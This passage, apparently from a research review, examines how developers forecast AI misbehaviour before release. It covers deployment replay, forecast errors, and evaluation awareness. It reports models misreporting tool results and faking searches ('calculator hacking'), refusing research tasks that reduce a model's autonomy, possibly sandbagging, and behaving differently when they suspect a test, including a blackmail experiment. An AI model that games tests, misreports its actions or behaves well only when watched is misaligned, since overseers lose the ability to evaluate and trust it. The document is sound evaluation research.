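| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The replay did much better than the hard prompts on large changes, but extremism accounts for most of its lead. The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and the replay was right on all five. Three of the five were changes in extremist content. No model produced any on the hard prompts, so that test showed a tie each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. OpenAI might fix this floor effect by writing harder extremism prompts. Without extremism, the replay was right on nine of the ten large changes and the hard prompts on seven. Across all 24 non-extremism changes, large and small, the replay led by only 17 to 16.

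Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. This matters little, because some of those changes were close to zero. For example, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so it can't tell which of its forecasts belong to the group in which 12 of 13 were correct. A more useful measure would be how often the replay is right when it forecasts a large change. In the published figures, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those 12. Its forecasts of size were less reliable. It forecast that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but they fell by about 10%.

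Ordering 20 of 27 pairs correctly corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.48. On this evidence, the replay has moderate relative validity in the weak form for successive models from one company, and it is much more dependable when the models differ a lot.

### Predicting rates

A model's failure rate on hard prompts is a very poor direct estimate of how common a behaviour will be in deployment. GPT-5.1 produced harassment on 29.4% of the hard harassment prompts but in only about 0.07% of real replies, a more than 400-fold difference. OpenAI can convert such scores into deployment rates with a formula fitted to earlier releases, but the formula is inaccurate when the score is zero. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, and the formula gave an estimate of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, close to the replay forecast of 12.0.

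The replay needs no conversion because its conversations are a random sample of real ones. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases). An error of that size would mean, for example, forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the real number is 10. Most errors were smaller than a factor of 2 to 5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

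| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
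| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this almost exactly.

The last row shows the method's worst forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast suggested that the habit had nearly disappeared, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

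The replay did better at detecting that calculator hacking existed. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases. They had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations and found calculator hacking through an automated search of the replies, so the method would have revealed it before release. However, this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

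Forecasts of this quality are risky for checking whether a model will stay below a limit. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. If OpenAI had required fewer than 50 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 36.5 and then exceeded the limit in real use.

### Why the correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence

On a log scale, the 60 forecasts correlate with the real rates at 0.91. Most of this correlation comes from differences between kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's real rates ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any set of forecasts with high rates for fabricated facts and low rates for extremism will correlate well with the real rates, even if it contains no information about GPT-5.4.

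GPT-5.2's old rates are a forecast of this kind. Their correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, calculated from the published figures, is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay. A developer choosing between two models needs to know which one lies about its tools more often, and the correlation across categories could be just as high if the replay always ranked the two models wrongly.

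Williams and colleagues' main test compared the replay forecasts with forecasts that assumed the old rates would not change. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). For GPT-5.4, both methods had a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

One reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Replay was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's announcement emphasises the categories with large changes. Selecting those categories favours replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5 times in each of them.

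The test doesn't show that the two forecasts are equally good, either. The scoring gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories largely determine the result. The replay's largest gain, from misreported tools, and its largest loss, from fabricated facts, nearly cancel out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, so fixing that error could have brought the result close to a tie.

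The replay also has a practical advantage, because a developer who assumes no change gets no warning when behaviour is about to change. If the retailer's new agent were going to misreport its tools three times as often as the old one, the retailer would probably accept some error in the stable categories in return for finding out.

### Forecasts revised after release

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

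When Williams and colleagues checked, they found two mistakes that had both favoured the replay. A calculation error had made the estimates from hard prompts worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. They published the results for all three stages.

| Stage | Replay beats no change | p | Replay beats hard prompts | p |
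|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

At every stage, the replay failed to significantly beat the assumption of no change. The evidence that it beats hard prompts is also weaker than the final p-value suggests. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say that nobody should treat that result as confirmatory. Only the forecasts in the first row existed before the release, and their advantage over hard prompts could easily be due to chance.

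The second filing still has some value because the team hadn't seen the answers and so couldn't have tuned the new predictions to fit them. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to use the simulation it has at the time, without improvements made six weeks later.

### Two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because it doesn't reproduce ChatGPT accurately, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This gave them three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

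- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations
- R, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own conversations again in the simulation
- P, the real rate in ChatGPT

The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

F/P = (F/R) × (R/P)

F and R use the same model and simulation, so F/R measures the effect of changing the conversations. R and P use the same model and conversations, so R/P measures the mismatch between the simulation and ChatGPT. For example, if P is 10, R is 5 and F is 6, the simulation halves the rate, the older conversations raise it by 20%, and the forecast is 40% too low. The two errors partly cancel here, as some errors did in the study.

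Differences between the simulation and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this. The explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool works.

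A developer can measure the mismatch before it releases anything. The retailer could replay its current agent on that agent's recent conversations and compare the rate of forbidden refunds in the replay with the agent's actual rate. If the replay gets the rate wrong, the retailer should fix the replay before using it on a new agent. Until then, collecting newer conversations would help less than this fix.

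This check could miss a fault in a simulated tool that the current agent rarely uses but the new one uses all the time. The finding that changed conversations matter less also comes from one pair of similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If the retailer lets its new agent handle bank disputes as well as refunds, last month's conversations will contain no bank disputes to replay.

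### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

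Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

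Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Across models and kinds of misbehaviour, the correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65. They also ranked the five models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing a model, and it shows that WildChat rates rank the models moderately well.

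WildChat works much less well for misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as misreporting tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the rest. That figure must depend heavily on how they averaged, because they also give a mean error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six. WildChat does worse on these categories because its conversations give an agent little opportunity to lie about a long task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

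They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But two tests can agree without predicting real behaviour. Groeger and Murphy's driving simulators agreed with each other but failed to predict errors on the road. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may partly measure ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

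### Use in release decisions

OpenAI began publishing replay results in its system cards before the study appeared, and has since changed the claims it draws from them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives estimated rates but calls the method experimental and says the estimates sometimes have significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) bases its forecast on a comparison between simulations of the new and old models, to cancel errors that affect both. In Blaauw's terms, OpenAI moved from a claim that needs absolute validity to one that needs only relative validity.

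The July forecast was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5. Two categories showed statistically significant changes: forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, and bad replies about mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI used a lenient cut-off of p = 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this cut-off would produce one false alarm on average, so either change could be noise.

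The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding agents, using a language model to imitate their tools. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's count was 53% lower, but because the counts are small, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff,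 because outside customers give agents different work.

By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. All of these results come from OpenAI, which wrote the grading instructions and trained the models that did the grading. Another company could repeat the study with its own models and conversations, but outside researchers would need access to private conversations to check the main result.

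## What changes when the agent can tell it is being tested

Drivers in a simulator always know that they are in one, yet comparisons between tasks often hold on the road. If every driver goes a little faster because a crash can't hurt them, that constant increase cancels in comparisons. An AI agent may or may not notice that it is in a sandbox, and some models notice more often than others. Awareness of the test can therefore change one model's behaviour more than another's, which can reverse their ranking.

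### How a less safe model can look safer

Suppose the retailer tests two new models, K and L. When they recognise a test, both pay a forbidden refund in 1% of conversations. When they think the customer is real, K pays one in 4% and L in 2%.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds when it suspects nothing | 4% | 2% |
| Forbidden refunds when it recognises a test | 1% | 1% |
| Share of sandbox conversations it recognises | 90% | 20% |
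| Rate measured in the sandbox | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Rate with real customers | 4% | 2% |

K's sandbox rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%, and L's is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.8%. The retailer would choose K because its sandbox rate is lower, but K pays twice as many forbidden refunds to real customers as L.

Write t for the share of test tasks that a model takes for tests, and d for the share of real tasks that it wrongly takes for tests. Write u for its misbehaviour rate when it suspects nothing, and v for its rate when it suspects a test. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

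deployment rate − sandbox rate = (t − d)(u − v)

The gap disappears if the model suspects real tasks as often as test tasks, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does.

Equal recognition rates would only partly solve the retailer's problem. If L also recognised 90% of the sandbox conversations as tests, its sandbox rate would be 1.1% and the ranking would be correct, but the retailer would see a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the models, when the real gap is 2. If both models recognised every test, both would have a sandbox rate of 1%.

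### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, may mention the test unprompted, and may behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. Only the change in behaviour distorts a misbehaviour rate, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, so most published figures cover recognition or mentions.

Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognise evaluations and whether it mentioned them in its reasoning. To test recognition, they had a separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classify it as real use or an evaluation. To find mentions, they used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. They also counted metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that works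 out how a grader will score its answer is metagaming even if it never mentions a test.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
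| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

In each group of conventional tests, GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. Obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, seemed to give most of them away. The real conversations it mistook for tests tended to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

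In the formula, t − d is about 0.94 for conventional tests and close to zero for replayed conversations. If GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, almost all of that difference could appear in conventional test results and almost none in replay results. But in these replays, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model would be continuing an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

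The table also shows why mentions are a poor measure of recognition. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every reward-hacking test, but it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Recognition when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two models, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

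*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also looked for awareness in the internal activity of six open models. In each model, the researchers found a signal that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. They then gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test and compared the signal with what each model wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the signal and the models' statements never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, a randomly chosen internal direction did at least as well. The signal may reflect awareness that the models don't express, or it may partly reflect differences in topic and style between tests and ordinary messages.

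Donnelly and colleagues tried to find out which internal signals are reliable by building a model whose awareness of being tested they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The model printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. When it was told in the instructions that the conversation was an evaluation, it printed the symbol on 94.3% of the HarmBench requests.

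The researchers used the symbol as a label and checked whether three families of interpretability methods could predict it from the model's internal activity. None consistently beat chance, even though the case was easy in some ways because the model relied on conspicuous clues. A developer therefore can't yet assume that such a method will reveal a release candidate's unstated awareness of being tested.

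### Recognition across models and training stages

When comparing models, it matters how much they differ in recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this recognition in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from, chosen separately for each model to bring out its full ability.

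AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The newest model tested from each of the three companies scored highest in its family, so the models that have since replaced them are probably at least as good at recognising tests.

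The newest models from the three companies differ by 0.06, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 0.13. Awareness of being tested is therefore more likely to distort a comparison between an old model and a new one than between current rivals. Developers compare old and new models whenever they claim that a release is safer than the last one.

These scores are lower than GPT-5.2's in OpenAI's study, which correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues included real coding sessions, which can look like programming tests, and evaluations built from realistic professional tasks.

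Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test can depend entirely on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench, it almost never chose "to measure the model's performance". When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always identified a test. Both answers are reasonable, because a programming benchmark made from real bug reports is both a practical task and a test. Since the answer depends on the wording, t has no single value for a given model and sandbox.

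Li and colleagues also found that how real a transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote it. Every judge model, whichever company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts, enough to change which models appear best at recognising tests. The difference persisted after each judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages in its own words. A retailer that tests one supplier's model by replaying conversations from another supplier's agent could therefore make the test look more realistic to one candidate than to the other.

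Training can change awareness too. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. On two sets of harmful requests, the model mentioned being tested about equally often after each of the first two stages of fine-tuning, and much more often after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, also report a jump early in fine-tuning. They used the same automated judge at every stage, so a change of judge does not explain the jump.

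A model's ability to recognise tests weakens before-and-after comparisons of that model, which the driving evidence would suggest are the most reliable kind. If training makes a model refuse more harmful requests in a sandbox, the developer can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model became safer or became quicker to suspect a test.

### Clues from the task and clues from the environment

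*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of clue that can make an agent suspect a test. Some come from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously invented data or a user who writes like a language model, and others come from the task. If a customer offers the refund agent a bribe, the agent may suspect a test even in a perfect copy of the shop, because real customers rarely offer bribes.

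The institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. It used Petri, in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tools for another. Souly and colleagues found plain Petri unrealistic, so they reconstructed the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by inspecting the requests it sends.

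To measure how much the test environment itself helps models recognise a test, researchers had a language model summarise tasks from records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code. They ran the same tasks in the test setup and showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one from the setup. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the test transcript 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers ran their sabotage scenarios in the same setup, all the models they asked could distinguish the scenarios from real use. The models' explanations often mentioned that the situations were unusually sensitive or high-stakes.

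So the environment had become convincing for ordinary coding, and most of the remaining suspicion came from the tasks. The 62% figure may be biased, because all of the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself. Li and colleagues found that transcripts by Opus 4.5 look especially real, so part of the apparent realism may have come from the model's style.

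Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be harmless if the same tasks occur in deployment. An agent that suspects a test whenever a customer offers a bribe will also suspect one in the real shop. Both t and d in the formula are then high, so the sandbox rate is about right. This argument is convincing for tasks that real users bring regularly, but weaker for sabotage, because a model in a real company may have evidence that it is not being tested, of a kind no test reproduces, and it could wait for a real opportunity.

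The institute found no confirmed sabotage by Opus 4.5 Preview, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers considered them false alarms. Because the models could tell these scenarios from real use, the result is better evidence of how they behave when they may suspect a test (v) than when they suspect nothing (u).

In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 26.5% when it did not. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 17.1% and 12.7% of cases, respectively, although it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the scenarios when asked. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

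Such figures also depend on which branches of a conversation the researchers count. When the agent mentions a test, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try another approach, creating a new branch each time. A developer that reported only the last branch would get a lower rate, partly because the model had abandoned the branches where the agent was suspicious. Souly and colleagues report the last branch separately from the average over all branches.

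Both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused the research tasks openly, for example when the work would reduce a model's autonomy. In a later round, UK AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the most recent models it tested almost never refused. Fewer refusals make a sabotage test more informative, because an agent that declines the work cannot sabotage it.

### What happens when researchers tell a model it is in a test

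The cleanest way to measure how awareness of testing affects behaviour is to keep the request the same and change only what the model is told. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They put one of four notes, or no note, before each request. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points.

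| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company keeps logs to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

Refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations of model and language when the note announced a safety evaluation. This consistency suggests a large shift common to all the combinations. A safety test that these models recognise would overstate how often they refuse harmful requests from real users, and by more than most release limits allow.

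The note's effect also varied by language and model. It raised the average refusal rate by 10.6 points in English and by 11.2 to 16.1 points in the other languages. Gemma-3-27B's rate rose less in every Indian language than in English. In Telugu and Kannada, it already refused more than 91% of harmful requests without the note, so its rate had little room to rise. If the models recognised a test, the others would look closer to Gemma in those two languages than they are.

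The full effect of awareness may be larger than the 13.8 points, because some models may have suspected a test even without a note, since many harmful requests look like test questions. But a note that explicitly announces a test is a stronger signal than anything in most sandboxes, so models that only suspect a test may react less.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports a similar pattern without announcements. Across six models from four companies, prompts taken from evaluations drew 7.5 to 13.0 points more refusals than prompts taken from real use. The two sets of prompts differed, though, and the evaluation prompts may have asked for more harmful things. If awareness did explain the whole difference, it could change the gap between any two of these models by at most 5.5 points, so a model that refused more by a wider margin in evaluation would also refuse more in real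 use.

### Why studies of awareness and behaviour disagree

Four well-known studies seem to contradict one another. Donnelly and colleagues summarise their designs and results.

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements of awareness into open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.
- Schoen and colleagues (2025) also inserted or removed such reasoning, but counted covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule and hides it. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test.
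- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, for example by refusing more harmful requests.
- Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned in training how evaluations work. These models scored as safer even when they did not mention being in a test.

Feng and colleagues offer the best explanation of how these results could all be right. In the open model QwQ-32B, they identified 5,000 neurons (individual units of the network) that are unusually active or inactive when the model writes that it may be in a test. When they held these neurons at their ordinary values, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test, and the written mentions accounted for only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals.

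About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse, whether or not it writes anything about a test. When the researchers blocked the neurons' effect on awareness but preserved this direct effect on refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back.

This would explain why editing the written statement can have little effect, as Knecht and colleagues found, even though models that make the statement refuse much more often, as Aranguri and Bloom found. It also fits the safer scores that Deckenbach and colleagues saw without any statement. It does not explain why covert actions fell when Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning. A written thought about a test may matter more when a model plans a long series of actions than when it decides whether to answer one request, but nobody has compared the two in the same model.

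Another explanation is that editing the reasoning may not change what the model believes. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before a sentence about being in a test and let the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, it soon wrote the same kind of sentence again. Inserting "this is a test" should likewise make little difference to a model that has already recognised the test. A small effect could therefore mean either that awareness is unimportant or that the experiment barely changed the model's awareness. In Kimi K2.5, by contrast, Aranguri and Bloom had found that the sentence about being in a test did itself change how often the model complied.

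A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks is being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests that had made it especially suspicious of being tested. It refused in 34.7% of the runs where it didn't mention a test, 42.6% of those where it thought its capabilities were being tested, and 79.8% of those where it thought its safety was being tested. A study would therefore find a larger effect if its models mostly suspected a safety test than if they mostly suspected a capability test.

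Some of that difference comes from the requests, because a more blatant request makes a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. When Zhuang and Aranguri weighted every request equally, the gap narrowed from 45 points to 35, with refusal rates of 38.8% with no mention of a test and 73.6% with a suspected safety test. They also inserted sentences about each kind of test into reasoning that had shown no awareness of being tested. A sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse produced refusal rates 21.9 points apart. But their paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence raised refusals, so the experiment shows only that the perceived purpose of the test matters.

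Taken together, the evidence suggests that models act more cautiously on average when they can tell they are being tested, at least in how often they refuse requests. The size of this effect varies with the model, the language and what the model suspects the test is for. Because any of these factors can keep the effect from shifting all results by the same amount, the evidence doesn't support a standard correction.

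### When a model behaves worse because nothing seems real

Test awareness can also make a model less careful. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. When they increased or reduced the internal signal of test awareness, the effect on safety differed between models in both direction and size. A refund agent that thinks the shop is a copy and no money will move might pay a refund it would have denied a real customer.

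In that case v is larger than u, and the sandbox overstates misbehaviour. If model M pays forbidden refunds in 2% of real conversations and 6% of conversations it recognises as tests, and it recognises half of the sandbox conversations, its sandbox rate is 4%. The retailer might choose model K over M because K's sandbox rate is 1.3%, even though K's real rate is 4%. Awareness distorts comparisons between models most when it makes one more careful and another less careful, because the two errors add up.

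Awareness of being tested can also make capability scores too low or too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or use its knowledge that a task is a benchmark to cheat and score too well. A developer therefore can't know which way awareness skews a sandbox result without measuring its effect on the model in question.

### Attempts to reduce awareness

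*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model.

Making tests more realistic is the best-supported way to keep agents from recognising them. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real use. However, replay works only for tasks that people already give to agents. Making simulated tools convincing is a separate problem, and even perfect tools would not remove clues in the task itself.

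Changing the instructions can also make an agent less aware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios that give an agent a reason to act against its employer. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was, and it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking. A developer can use this only if the deployed agent also runs without those instructions, because otherwise the tested agent differs from the one customers will use.

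Filtering the training data would address the kind of awareness that Deckenbach and colleagues studied, where a model has learned how evaluations work. Thorough filtering is probably hard, because papers, test questions and news about AI safety are spread across the public internet.

Developers can also remove signs of awareness from a model's reasoning, but the model may still behave differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. It still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a second, smaller model still showed a gap of 65.3 points.

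*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports that similar models normally state nearly all of their awareness of being tested when they can reason first. Unstated awareness became significant when the researcher told them to answer immediately. Mentions of testing may therefore be a fair guide to awareness in an agent that reasons at length, as long as nobody has trained or filtered those mentions away.

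Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test misses. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an experiment in which a model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. After researchers removed 28 internal directions linked to evaluation awareness, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

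The experiment does not establish that the rate in a real office would be 13 in 180, or 7%. The intervention may have shown what the model does when it suspects nothing, or it may have directly weakened the model's restraint. Direct weakening accounted for about half of the refusals lost in QwQ-32B. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite work in which unrelated internal directions had as much effect as those chosen to suppress awareness. A developer would need to repeat the experiment with unrelated directions, and with a version of the intervention that leaves refusal intact, before drawing conclusions about deployment.

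Suppressing test awareness can also change the mix of suspicions without removing them. When Zhuang and Aranguri suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, the share of suspicious runs that suspected a capability test fell from 28.9% to 18.7%. The share that suspected a safety test fell only from 43.9% to 37.7%, and the share with vague suspicions rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. Knowing that a method halved awareness is therefore not enough to tell whether it removed the suspicions that affect refusals most.

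The retailer can't inspect the neurons of its suppliers' models, but it could add a line to some sandbox conversations saying that they are a test. This would lower the rate of forbidden refunds from 1.3% to 1.0% for model K, and from 1.8% to 1.0% for model L. L would look like the model that behaves well only under observation, although K reacts more strongly when it recognises a test. K's rate falls less because K had already recognised most of the sandbox conversations as tests.

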